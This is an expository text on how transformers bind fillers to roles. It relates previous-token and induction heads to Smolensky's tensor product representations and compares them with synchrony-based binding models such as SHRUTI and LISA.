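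A transformer doesn't label the contents of the residual stream as roles or fillers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes the stream after two attention heads have written to it in turn. The second head copies from a position the first head has already written to, so it copies both that position's original contents and what the first head added. The result is a sum of four token embeddings and four position vectors. The heads' output matrices rotate each term into its own subspace, and a third head could build its queries and keys from any of these terms. Whether a term works as an address or as content therefore depends on the matrices that later read it.

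### Keys as roles and values as fillers

Attention already has a division of this kind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a token's key as a label for the information it offers, and its value as the information itself. Dhayalkar's *Attention as Binding* (2026) develops this into a general account of transformers in which keys represent roles, values represent fillers, and a query specifies the role whose filler the head should retrieve. The attention weights then perform a "soft" unbinding, returning a weighted mixture of fillers instead of a single one.

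Under this account, the role and filler differ between the two heads of the induction circuit. The previous-token head, which writes the previous-token information, fits the positional reading. Its key carries A's position and its value carries A's identity, so the role is a position and the filler is A. The induction head, which uses that information, fits the context reading. Its key at B carries "comes right after A" and its value carries B, so the role is "comes right after A" and the filler is B.

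According to Dhayalkar, attention comes close to true unbinding when the keys are nearly perpendicular, so that one role does not retrieve another's filler, and the head concentrates its attention on a few positions. Real heads often break these conditions because their keys overlap, their attention is spread out, or they serve several functions at once. The sharpest previous-token heads put 99 per cent of their attention on one position, so they satisfy the second condition about as well as any head could.

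But the account is conceptual and reports no experiments. It is also so permissive that every attention head counts as retrieving fillers from roles, since every head has keys and values. This includes a head that attends to the start of the text whatever the input. Calling a key a role describes how the head uses it, but doesn't show whether the key vector has separate parts for "comes right after" and for A.

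### Gaps in a text

The clearest example of the context reading is a different kind of language model, the masked diffusion model. It starts with a text in which placeholders hide some or all of the tokens, and it fills them in using the context on both sides instead of writing from left to right. A hidden position has a role that needs a filler, but no current token to build a query from, because every placeholder has the same embedding.

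In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small diffusion models with up to three layers of attention and no MLPs. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, with some tokens hidden in one copy. The models with two or three layers learned to find the matching place in the other copy and fill in the hidden tokens, about equally well whether that copy came earlier or later.

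The first layer contained one dominant head that copied from the token on the left and one that copied from the token on the right. Heads in the second layer compared what those two heads wrote at the gap with what they wrote elsewhere. In an ordinary induction head, only the key is built from a neighbour, but in the diffusion models the query came from neighbours too, so the heads matched one context against another.

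Catruna and Radoi's experiments suggest that the models did not treat a gap between X and Y as a single role, even though it looks just like the role Smolensky defined for letters, "preceded by X and followed by Y". In one test, they gave a model the gap "X _ Y" and two possible sources elsewhere in the text. "X A Q" matched only on the left and supported the answer A, while "J B Y" matched only on the right and supported B. The model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. When they disabled the head that copied from the left, the prediction shifted towards B, and when they disabled the one that copied from the right, it shifted towards A.

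The models are better described as adding up evidence from two roles, "comes right after X" and "comes right before Y", than as using a single combined role. If the role were a tensor product of X and Y, and the vectors for different tokens were perpendicular, "between X and Y" would have no overlap with "between X and Q", so a match on only one side would not help. In fact, it helped about half as much as a match on both sides. In the two-layer models, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 2.23 when only the tokens to the left of the gap were visible and by 4.39 when both sides were visible. The token became about 9 times as likely in the first case and about 80 times as likely in the second.

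They also used weaker heads that copied from two positions away. Matching two neighbours on each side, instead of one, raised the score from 2.28 to 4.29, and matching more than two made little difference. So the context that served as an address extended about two tokens on each side.

### Memory for lists of words

Psychologists have also proposed that people store items together with their context. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then name as many as they can in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to next recall a word that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than before it.

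The *contextual maintenance and retrieval* model, or CMR, explains this with a "temporal context", a vector that changes gradually as each word arrives. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared this model with induction heads. In its simplest form, the context after word i is

tᵢ = ρ · tᵢ₋₁ + β · fᵢ

where fᵢ is the vector for the word, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps its length constant. CMR stores each word with the context that was in place just before it arrived. To recall the next word, it uses the current context as a cue. The context thus acts as the key, or role, and the word acts as the value, or filler.

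If β is 1, the context is simply the previous word. After recalling word k, the model then retrieves

Σᵢ fᵢ · (fᵢ₋₁ · fₖ)

in which each word counts in proportion to how well its predecessor matches the word just recalled. This is what an induction head computes, except that it has no softmax. The model recites the list in its original order, a behaviour known as chaining.

People's recall is less strict, and a smaller β reproduces it better. With β at 0.7, ρ is about 0.71, so the context contains the previous word with a weight of 0.70, the one before it with 0.50 and the one before that with 0.36. This cue matches the right place best but also partly matches the places nearby. As β gets smaller, the context depends less on any single word and becomes more like a rough marker of time. CMR thus covers a range between context roles and positional roles.

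Li and colleagues found a similar spread in trained models. In GPT-2 small, induction heads' scores before softmax were highest for the token after the earlier occurrence, but also raised for nearby tokens. Across 12 models, CMR fitted the scores of the strongest induction heads much better than a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were high but below 1, in a similar range to those for people.

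However, the circuit that Li and colleagues consider closest to CMR uses **Q-composition** instead of a previous-token head. In Q-composition, a later head builds its *query* from what an earlier head wrote. When A appears for the second time, the earlier head finds the first A and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the position after the first A and copies the token there.

This circuit makes the same predictions, but the role is a position. It finds the position of the filler A, then retrieves the filler B from the next position. We therefore cannot tell from a model's predictions alone which kind of role it uses. The weights of the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed showed K-composition, which favours the context reading for that model.

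### Is "before me" a role at all?

One objection applies to both readings. A role such as "agent" seems to be one of several places in a larger structure, whereas "before" is a relation between two tokens that happen to be neighbours. On this view, a previous-token head records a relation between two tokens and does not bind a filler to a role.

Smolensky considered this objection and answered it with a standard device from logic. In the string "abc", the relation *left-of* holds between a and b, and between b and c. We can also say that a has the property *left-of-b* and b has the property *left-of-c*. Each property is a role with one filler, and the role has its own structure, since *left-of-b* consists of b in the role *left-of*. Whether we start from relations or from roles, the tensor product combines the same three vectors, for a, b and *left-of*. Similarly, "B comes after A" becomes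 B in the role "after A", which is itself A in the role "after".

Familiar roles are also relational, since an agent is always the agent *of* something. Smolensky analyses an earlier model of sentence understanding as having roles such as "loves-agent" and "eat-instrument", which combine a verb with a more general role. If "agent of loving" is a role, "successor of A" should probably be one too.

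This seems a good answer to the claim that relations and roles differ in kind. But the device works for any relation, so it cannot show that a particular network represents the relation separately from the items. In a previous-token head, the only thing that could represent "before" is the transformation by the OV matrix.

The diffusion models give some evidence that such a transformation can mark a specific relation. Their first layer copied tokens from both sides, so a code that recorded only "X is nearby" would not have distinguished left neighbours from right ones. Catruna and Radoi broke down the induction heads' attention scores and found that each head relied mainly on comparing left neighbours with left neighbours, or right with right. These comparisons contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term contributed less than 2.4. The same token therefore affected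 the score differently depending on which side it came from.

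## Is the write a tensor product?

If the OV matrix is what marks a token as "previous", it serves the same purpose as Smolensky's role vector. Smolensky bound a filler to a role by multiplying the two together, and a previous-token head similarly multiplies the filler by its OV matrix.

### The tensor product and unbinding

A **tensor product representation**, or TPR, starts with a vector f for the filler and a vector r for the role. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. If f has n entries and r has m, the table has n × m. A structure with several bindings is the sum of their tables:

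T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The sequence "A B" has the fillers A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) and the roles "first" = (1, 0) and "second" = (0.6, 0.8). The table for A in first place has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the table for B in second place has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For "B A", the same two rows appear in the opposite order, so the two sequences have different codes.

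To unbind a role, we multiply the table by a suitable vector. Smolensky proved that this can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an *unbinding vector*, which gives 1 when multiplied by its own role and 0 when multiplied by any other. For "first", this vector is (1, −0.75), because 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying the table by this vector gives (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0), which is A.

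A simpler method uses the role vector itself, but this introduces errors when roles overlap. Multiplying the table by "first" gives (1, 0.6), which is A plus 60 per cent of B. In general, when we unbind role i this way, the filler of role j intrudes with a weight of

(rᵢ · rⱼ) / ‖rᵢ‖²

relative to the correct filler. For roles of equal length, this is the cosine of the angle between them, so perpendicular roles cause no error.

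If the role vectors are random, the expected size of an intrusion falls with the square root of the number of dimensions. Smolensky's formula gives about 0.10 for 64 dimensions. The expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 11 bindings in 64 dimensions and about 36 in 768. He notes that this estimate is pessimistic because positive and negative errors partly cancel. A network of fixed size can therefore keep storing new bindings, but retrieval gradually becomes less accurate. He calls this "graceful saturation" and contrasts it with a set of registers, which works perfectly until it is full and then can't store anything more.

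The formula for T is also the formula for the associative memory that Bietti and colleagues used to describe induction heads. Smolensky pointed out this identity in 1990, observing that the activity of a unit that represents part of a binding corresponds to the strength of a connection in a network that learns to associate roles with fillers. So the induction head's QK matrix, which pairs each token's embedding with its transformed copy, also has the form of a TPR. But training fixes those pairs in the weights, whereas the previous-token write changes with every text.

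### A role stored in a matrix

A TPR is a table, while the residual stream is a vector whose length doesn't depend on the number of roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore use *linearly transformed* TPRs. They multiply the entries of the table by a matrix W and add a constant vector to get a vector of the length the network uses.

Now suppose the role never changes. Entry k of the transformed binding is

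Σᵢ Σⱼ Wₖ,ᵢⱼ · fᵢ · rⱼ = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Wₖ,ᵢⱼ · rⱼ) · fᵢ

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the filler. If we collect these sums into a matrix and call it M_r, we get

W · (f ⊗ r) = M_r · f

Binding any filler to a fixed role is therefore the same as multiplying the filler by a fixed matrix. The role vector no longer appears separately because it is built into the matrix.

The derivation also works in reverse. Given a matrix for each role, we can represent role 1 by (1, 0, 0, …), role 2 by (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and put the matrices side by side to form W. The transformed TPR is then the sum of each filler multiplied by its role's matrix. After a sharp previous-token head has written to it, the residual stream is

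xₜ + OV · xₜ₋₁

and this has the required form. The role "current" has the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the role "previous" has OV. The stream is therefore a linearly transformed TPR with two bindings. (Most models also rescale each vector before a head reads it, which this formula leaves out.)

The hand-built induction circuit for A B C A is the simplest example. If the role "current" is (1, 0) and the role "previous" is (0, 1), the tensor products reproduce the circuit's six coordinates.

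| Position | Sum of bindings | Current and previous coordinates | Result of unbinding "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ⊗ (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0 | nothing |
| 2 | B ⊗ (1, 0) + A ⊗ (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 | A |
| 3 | C ⊗ (1, 0) + B ⊗ (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0 | B |
| 4 | A ⊗ (1, 0) + C ⊗ (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 | C |

Smolensky calls this kind of code a *role register*, and NETtalk's pools of letter units worked the same way. In the example, each filler is also a single unit, but the construction also works for real embeddings, which are patterns over many coordinates.

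He preferred codes in which roles are patterns too. We can turn the example into one by changing "current" to (0.8, 0.6) and "previous" to (−0.6, 0.8). The vector at position 2 becomes (−0.6, 0.8, 0) followed by (0.8, 0.6, 0), so both halves now contain a mixture of A and B. To unbind "previous", we add −0.6 times the first half to 0.8 times the second. The result is (1, 0, 0), or A, as before.

According to Smolensky, these two kinds of code produce identical behaviour in a network whose units only compute weighted sums, although damage and learning may affect them differently. An attention head reads the residual stream through matrices, so it can use either kind equally well. This weakens his complaint about registers for transformers. In a trained model, the "previous" register is already spread over many coordinates.

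The matrix form also counts against the suggestion that "preceded by b" is just one of 50,000 separate features. Giving each feature its own arbitrary direction in a 768-dimensional stream would take 38.4 million numbers, but the two matrices that make up OV in a 64-dimensional head contain only 98,304. The head can't assign the directions independently, so the copies preserve relations between the original embeddings. For example, the difference between "preceded by *cat*" and "preceded by *cats*" is OV times the difference between the embeddings of "cat" and "cats". If "dog" and "dogs" differ in the same way as "cat" and "cats", their copies will also differ in the same way.

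However, every attention head writes a linear function of what it reads, so all of them pass this test. The tensor-product form follows from the architecture, so previous-token heads don't have to learn it. A sharp previous-token head is distinctive because its matrix always goes with the same relation. If a head attended to a verb in one sentence and a comma in the next, the formula would still hold, but the role would be much harder to identify.

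### Moving every token to the next position

A second correspondence covers the whole text at once. Let eₜ be a vector with a 1 in place t and 0 everywhere else. We can write the residual streams at all positions as a single TPR, with positions as roles:

Σₜ eₜ ⊗ xₜ

The tensor product representation of the sequence A B C A is e₁ ⊗ A + e₂ ⊗ B + e₃ ⊗ C + e₄ ⊗ A. A transformer starts with these bindings as its registers, and its maximum text length determines how many there are.

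Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as the tensor product of two matrices. One is the table of attention weights, which we can call S, and the other is OV. The first acts on the role and the second on the filler:

(S ⊗ OV) · (eₜ ⊗ xₜ) = (S · eₜ) ⊗ (OV · xₜ)

In a sharp previous-token head, position t + 1 attends only to position t, so S turns eₜ into eₜ₊₁. The head's output is therefore

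Σₜ eₜ₊₁ ⊗ OV · xₜ

In the example, the head adds OV · A at position 2, OV · B at position 3 and OV · C at position 4. Position 3 now holds C + OV · B, the same vector that the first correspondence gave. The first position has no predecessor, so it can attend only to itself. The last token isn't copied forward because no position follows it.

The two correspondences combine into a product of three vectors. At position 3, the write contributes e₃ ⊗ "previous" ⊗ B, whose factors represent where the information is, what relation it records and which token it concerns. Smolensky allowed for products of three or more vectors in order to represent nested structures.

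But the second correspondence makes "binding" a slightly misleading name for what the head does, because B was bound to position 2 before the head acted. The head makes a transformed copy of B and binds the copy to position 3, so "rebinding" is a better name.

It also shows that S is the part of the operation that can change while the model is running. Redirecting L4H11's attention in the "ninja turtle pirate" test changed S but not OV, and the head then wrote a different token at "pirate", still marked as "previous". When attention is less sharp and several positions attend to the same token, S turns that token's role into a weighted blend of positions. McCoy and colleagues note that the TPR formalism can handle a filler bound to such a blend, although their experiments used only distinct roles.

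### Permutations and other codes for order

The tensor product of two vectors with 1,000 entries each is a table of a million entries, and binding that table to a third such vector produces a billion. *Vector symbolic architectures* are schemes that avoid this growth by compressing each binding into a vector of the original length. One of them, Multiply-Add-Permute, multiplies vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the diagonal of the full table. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs.

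For order, these schemes often use a **permutation**, a fixed reshuffling of a vector's entries. If ρ is the permutation, "A then B" becomes

ρ(A) + B

This has the same form as OV · xₜ₋₁ + xₜ. A permutation is also a matrix, so the operation again encodes the role, which has no vector of its own. Before transformers were introduced, Gallant and Okaywe's *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2013) went further and used matrices as roles, with matrix multiplication as its general method of binding.

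Reversing a permutation recovers the original vector exactly. A permutation also preserves the angles between vectors, so the vectors for two similar words remain similar. OV has neither property in general. Permutations can also be repeated, so that ρ(ρ(A)) + ρ(B) + C represents a sequence of three. But a previous-token head acts only once as the model processes a text, and a head in a later layer has a different OV.

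A permutation, however, can turn one vector into another that is already in use, because it doesn't depend on what else is in the space. If ρ moves each entry one place to the right, it turns A = (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), which is B. Designers avoid such collisions by using random vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, so that a reshuffled vector is almost perpendicular to all the others. A transformer can instead learn an OV matrix that writes the copies to a part of the residual stream where they cause little interference.

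### What the head lacks

Smolensky also described a network that computes tensor products. It has one group of units for the filler, another for the role, and a binding unit for every pair of filler and role units, which multiplies their activities. If we put a new pattern on the role units, the same network binds the filler to that new role. It can also unbind, using the role to recover the filler or the filler to recover the role.

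A previous-token head has nothing that corresponds to the role units. It resembles a machine that can only triple numbers: each output is a product, but the machine can't multiply by four. The residual stream also contains no vector that means "previous", so a later component can't use the token B to retrieve one. A later head can detect B in the "previous" role only if it has learned a matrix that fits the previous-token head's OV matrix.

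The head also binds only part of the filler. A true tensor product with any nonzero role preserves the whole filler, since with only one binding, multiplying the table by r and dividing by ‖r‖² returns f. In a model with 64-dimensional heads and a 768-dimensional stream, the OV matrix erases at least 704 dimensions of what it reads. Gemma's apostrophe head is an extreme case. For induction, this loss matters little as long as the copies of different tokens stay distinct.

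Another difference is that exact unbinding is guaranteed only before W compresses the table. A table with two roles and 768-dimensional fillers has 1,536 entries, but the stream has only 768, so no matrix can recover all the table's entries from the stream. A later head can read the previous token reliably only if the vectors for current tokens lie mostly outside the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Otherwise, one role intrudes into another, as in the unwanted term u(a)ᵀ · QK · u(c) in the induction head's score.

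Zhang and McCoy ran into the same difficulty with recurrent networks. They approximated some networks' internal vectors, which had 256 entries, with TPRs of 4,096 entries. To recover the large table from the small vector, they used an approximate inverse of W that reduces the influence of directions W almost erases. This worked well enough to extract the fillers. They have no principled explanation for why it worked, but suggest that the tables may use only a small part of the available space. The same could be true of the residual stream, where the vectors for real tokens are far from filling the available space.

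### The argument for an explicit product

In *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019), Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues argued that standard attention is poorly suited to representing structure and that an explicit product would work better. Their example is the formula (a/b)/(c/d), which a network must not confuse with (a/d)/(c/b).

They consider a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. In the first layer, the position of a attends to b and the position of c attends to d. The two streams become a + OV · b and c + OV · d. In the second layer, some other position attends equally to both, and its head, whose matrix we can call OV₂, writes

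½ · OV₂ · (a + OV · b + c + OV · d)

This sum would be the same if a had attended to d and c to b, so the second layer no longer represents which denominator belongs to which numerator. The same ambiguity arose with the pairs "ab" and "cd".

Their alternative, the **TP-Transformer**, adds a role vector to each head. The attending position computes this vector from its own stream and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the information it retrieves. So b arrives at a's position multiplied by a role that depends on a, and d arrives at c's position multiplied by a role that depends on c. Swapping b and d changes the sum as long as the two roles differ. The TP-Transformer set a record on a large dataset of math problems written as text.

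The argument is correct for the simplified network, but a standard transformer has another way to keep the pairs apart. If the second layer has two heads, one can attend to a and the other to c, and they can write to different subspaces:

OV₂ · (a + OV · b) + OV₃ · (c + OV · d)

Swapping b and d now changes the result, because b goes through OV₂ in one case and through OV₃ in the other. In terms of the first derivation, the combined matrices OV₂ · OV and OV₃ · OV act as two different roles. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer could use other heads or the nonlinear layers between them, but they are not sure that it would achieve a clean separation.

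This solution needs separate weights for every role, but a model has a limited number of heads. A TP-Transformer can compute a new role vector for each position with the same weights. This helps with nested formulas, where the number of roles grows with the depth of nesting. It makes little difference to a previous-token head, which needs only one role. The induction head also avoids the problem because it compares positions separately.

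### Evidence from trained networks

Transformers can use tensor products to process symbols if someone designs them to. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote symbolic programs and compiled them directly into the weights of a slightly modified transformer, so they knew the purpose of every connection. Their main task was to infer a template from one example and apply it to new material. Given an example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It should work equally well on meaningless strings. They also proved that their programming language can express any computation. McCoy and colleagues regard this TPR-based design as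 a demonstration of what transformers could do. Smolensky and colleagues leave open whether training leads to anything similar.

Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to the internal vectors of trained networks. They gave a small model, the *tensor product encoder*, the fillers and roles in each input. The encoder learned a vector for each filler and role, along with the matrix W, so that the transformed TPR came as close as possible to the network's vector.

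Zhang and McCoy first applied this method to six recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. On average, the TPRs accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the networks' vectors. When they replaced a network's vector with the TPR, the network produced the correct sequence more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The second test used 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with "subject", "verb" and "object" as roles. In three models designed to produce sentence embeddings, the TPRs accounted for between 90 and 94 per cent of the variation. The fit was weaker in language models, where they used the final-layer vector at the full stop:

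| Model | Share of variation the TPR accounts for |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74 per cent |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 per cent |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64 per cent |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker because nothing trains the vector at a full stop to summarise the sentence. The unexplained part may also have little to do with who did what to whom. For one of the recurrent networks, the TPR accounted for only 83 per cent of the variation, but the network still produced perfect answers from it. When McCoy and colleagues applied their decoder test to simple subject-verb-object sentences, they could reconstruct every sentence from the TPRs alone.

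However, a good fit is weaker evidence for binding than it seems. The sentences used 82 different fillers and three roles, while the encoders' filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions and their role vectors had four. With that many dimensions, all the filler vectors can be linearly independent, and so can all the role vectors. The matrix W can then send each pairing to any vector, so the encoder could memorise one arbitrary direction for "actor as subject" and an unrelated one for "actor as object", which would be a list of separate features in the form of a TPR. McCoy and colleagues recognise that their method can find such solutions.

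The better test is to leave some pairings out when fitting the TPR. If "actor as subject" has an arbitrary direction, an encoder that has seen "actor" only as an object cannot predict it. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role. For sentences with the withheld pairings, the TPRs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the sentence-embedding models, compared with 97 per cent for other sentences. For the recurrent networks, they withheld one number at each position. The networks gave the right answer from the TPR 94 per cent of the time on average, though one scored only 82 per cent.

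They did not report this test for language models, but McCoy and colleagues did, comparing their results with the best score possible if the vectors for new pairings were arbitrary. With three new pairings in one input, the decoder could at best place the three leftover words at random, which would be right one time in six. The TPRs did substantially better than this kind of baseline in all seven language models. In a more detailed study of GPT-OSS, they did so on every task except arithmetic. This is much stronger evidence that the models combine fillers and roles systematically.

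Compression provides another test. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Earlier work had shown that its internal vectors contain the state of the whole board. This state can be read with 99 per cent accuracy using a separate direction for each combination of the 64 squares and three possible contents (own piece, opponent's piece or empty).

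Lee and colleagues replaced the 192 directions with a probe that treats squares as roles and their contents as fillers. The probe turns the model's vector into a table B and gives each combination of square s and content c the score

rₛᵀ · B · f_c

If the role vectors have 64 dimensions, every square can have its own dimension, and the probe is equivalent to the 192 directions. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for contents, squares have to share dimensions, and so do contents. The probe still reached 99 per cent accuracy, with 58 per cent as many parameters as the 192 directions. A standard compression method that doesn't use the distinction between squares and contents reached only 85 per cent with about the same number of parameters.

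They also changed the contents of squares in the model's vectors and checked whether its predicted moves changed accordingly. The tensor-product probe and the original directions both succeeded almost every time, so this result doesn't favour either description. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps separate subspaces for squares and contents. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues make a claim about the structure of the vectors in the networks they studied, not about how the networks produce them.

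For the previous-token write, by contrast, we know how the head produces the vector, and the formula guarantees without any fitting that the vector is a linear function of the filler. These studies add evidence that trained networks use related codes for roles such as "subject" and "third in the list", for which no single head and matrix are known in advance.

The Othello probe also has a set of meaningfully related roles, which a single previous-token head can't have. About 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a square's role vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board, a much higher share than in control probes trained on artificial data. Transformers have some heads that copy from one position back and others that copy from two. If their OV matrices were related in an orderly way, as ρ and ρ applied twice are in a permutation code, "one back" and "two back" would be points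 in a shared space of roles. If the matrices were unrelated, each head would have its own isolated role.

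## How does it compare with binding by synchrony?

A tensor product records a binding by changing the pattern of activity, so "A in first place" and "A in second place" are different patterns. Binding by synchrony leaves the patterns unchanged and uses timing instead. The units for an item and its role fire at the same moment, and those for other pairs fire at other moments.

### Firing together

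In the conventional theory of the brain, a cell's activity represents the presence of some feature. Von der Malsburg (1981) pointed out in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* that this theory cannot express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. The red apple and the green pear raise the same problem. He proposed that connections between cells can switch quickly between conducting and not conducting, and that correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals control the switching.

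Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systemic Reasoning*, used synchronous firing to explain fast everyday reasoning. In their version of Little Red Riding Hood, the wolf is about to attack when he hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers immediately understand why, though a full explanation is long. The wolf would have to approach the girl, she would scream, the woodcutters would hear her and come to protect her, and they might hurt the wolf.

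If people complete such a chain within hundreds of milliseconds, each step can take only tens of milliseconds. Shastri and Ajjanagadde thought this was too short for connections to change, so in their model the connections stay fixed and only the timing of activity varies. They called the model SHRUTI in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993).

### One inference, step by step

SHRUTI has a unit for each entity and for each role in a relation, though a more robust version replaces each unit with a small group. "Give" has three roles: giver, recipient and object given. To represent "John gave Mary a book", the units fire in a repeating cycle. The units for John and *giver* fire at one point, or **phase**, in the cycle, those for Mary and *recipient* at another, and those for the book and *object given* at a third.

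Suppose the network has two rules: whoever receives something owns it, and whoever owns something can sell it. Each rule consists of links between roles. The first has one link from *recipient* to *owner* and another from *object given* to *object owned*. A unit that receives a rhythmic input starts firing in time with it, so each phase passes along the links.

| Phase | At the start | After one cycle | After two cycles |
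|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, giver | no change | no change |
| 2 | Mary, recipient | owner joins | potential seller joins |
| 3 | book, object given | object owned joins | object for sale joins |

After one cycle, *owner* fires in time with Mary and *object owned* fires in time with the book, so the network has inferred that Mary owns the book. One cycle later, it has inferred that she can sell it. *Giver* has no outgoing links, so no new roles fire in time with John.

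The links carry only pulses, whose timing identifies Mary, so the same links would work for any other recipient. SHRUTI also doesn't need a connection between Mary and *owner*, or between any other temporary filler and its role. Connecting each of perhaps hundreds of thousands of possible fillers to every role would take an enormous number of links.

If a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, the two inferences take 20 milliseconds. The time depends on the length of the chain and not on the number of rules, because all the rules can run in parallel. Later simulations with more conservative settings were slower. In *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System* (Shastri, 1992), the network was given "John loves Susan" and "Susan loves Tom" and took 320 milliseconds to infer that John is jealous of Tom.

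The network also has to read its bindings, for example to compare them with a fact in long-term memory. The unit for the stored fact "John gave Mary the book" activates only after a full cycle of uninterrupted input from "give". Each role interrupts this input when it fires, unless the stored filler for that role fires at the same time. The question "Did John give Mary something?" therefore activates the unit, but "Did Mary give John the book?" does not, because *giver* fires in Mary's phase, when the John unit is silent, and so interrupts the input.

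### Where the limits come from

Each entity needs its own phase, so the number of entities that SHRUTI can handle at once is roughly

longest possible cycle / width of a phase

where the width is the period within which pulses count as simultaneous. In 1990, Shastri and Ajjanagadde assumed a cycle of 10 milliseconds and a width of 1 millisecond. This gives ten entities, or about seven with some allowance for noise.

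Two years later, Shastri used recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Groups of cells fired in rhythm, with cycles of about 12 to 28 milliseconds, mostly within 3 milliseconds of one another. A cell could thus be up to 3 milliseconds early or late, so a cautious estimate of the width is 6 milliseconds. Dividing the longest cycle, 28 milliseconds, by 6 gives about five entities. Seven entities would require a width of 4 milliseconds. Shastri thought a width below 3 milliseconds unlikely, which puts the upper limit at about ten entities.

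He found it remarkable that this limit is so close to seven plus or minus two, the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. But the match is weak evidence for synchrony, because the estimates from the recordings range from five to ten.

The limit is on the number of entities, not the number of bindings. Mary can be recipient, owner and potential seller at once because all three roles share her phase.

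Noise also limits the length of a chain of inferences. If a cycle is ten pulses long and contains seven entities, the gaps between pulses are about 0.4 of a pulse wide, and each pulse can drift by half of that before it can overlap a neighbour. If every link shifts the timing by up to 5 per cent of a pulse, cross-talk could begin after four links. With five entities, the gaps are as wide as the pulses, and the chain can have ten links.

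SHRUTI also has a limit on how many instances of one relation it can represent. If John gave Mary a book and Susan gave Tom a ball, *giver* would fire with both John and Susan, and *recipient* with both Mary and Tom, so nothing would show that John's gift went to Mary. Smolensky's network had the same problem with the pairs "ab" and "cd" under positional roles.

SHRUTI can avoid this by having several copies of the units for each relation, but this takes more units and can slow inference. With k copies, a relation needs k times as many units, a rule can need up to k² times as many, and inference can take up to k times as long. Three copies therefore need between three and nine times as many units as one. Shastri predicted that the brain supports perhaps no more than three instances of a relation. This number is a judgement about how many extra units and how much extra time are acceptable,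 whereas the limit on entities follows from measured rhythms.

*A Connectionist Model of Reflective Reasoning Using Temporal Properties of Node Firing* (Sougné, 1996) reports a test of a related model, in which verbs need phases too, on 30 people. One group reasoned from the rule that if Tom gives Gus a candy, he has also given one to Lawrence, which takes six phases. In the other group's rule, if Tom gives Gus a candy, he has stolen money from Mary, which takes eight. Responses took 4.9 seconds on average with six phases and 6.5 with eight, and people with the eight-phase rule contradicted themselves more often. These results fit the model, but the eight-phase rule also contains more distinct items to remember, so any theory that assumes limited memory would predict the same results.

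Sougné also gave people four statements about who was in love with whom and asked whose love was returned. People answered correctly 92 per cent of the time when the statements described two couples, but only 66 per cent of the time when they described one. Both sets had four instances of the same relation, so the number of instances can't explain the difference. Sougné suggests that people merge several instances into a summary when they can, and a fixed limit of three doesn't account for this merging.

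### Synchrony with patterns

SHRUTI's units for John, Mary and the book don't overlap, so they don't show that Mary is more like John than like a book. *Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) combines synchrony with overlapping patterns in LISA, a model of how people find and use analogies. In LISA, John activates units such as *human*, *adult* and *male*, while Mary activates *human*, *adult* and *female*. The role of lover has its own pattern, with units such as *actor* and *emotion*. To represent "John loves Mary", John's pattern fires together with the lover's, then Mary's with the beloved's, and the two pairs keep alternating. Because similar statements share units, an active statement tends to activate its analogues in memory.

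Hummel and Holyoak chose synchrony because they thought codes combining role and filler lose information about similarity. If one unit represents "John as lover" and another represents "John as beloved", then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have no units in common. They argued that tensor products don't solve this problem, because the more similarity any combined code preserves, the less well it represents bindings.

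Smolensky's formulas partly support this. When the same filler f is bound to two roles, the similarity between f ⊗ r₁ and f ⊗ r₂ is the cosine of the angle between the role vectors. If the role vectors have equal length, the same cosine measures how much one role's filler intrudes on the other's in simple unbinding, so intrusion increases with similarity.

But Smolensky's unbinding vectors can remove the intrusion, although they amplify noise in the code by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the roles. This factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. So a tensor product can preserve a fair amount of similarity between roles and still keep their bindings separate, as long as the roles are not almost identical.

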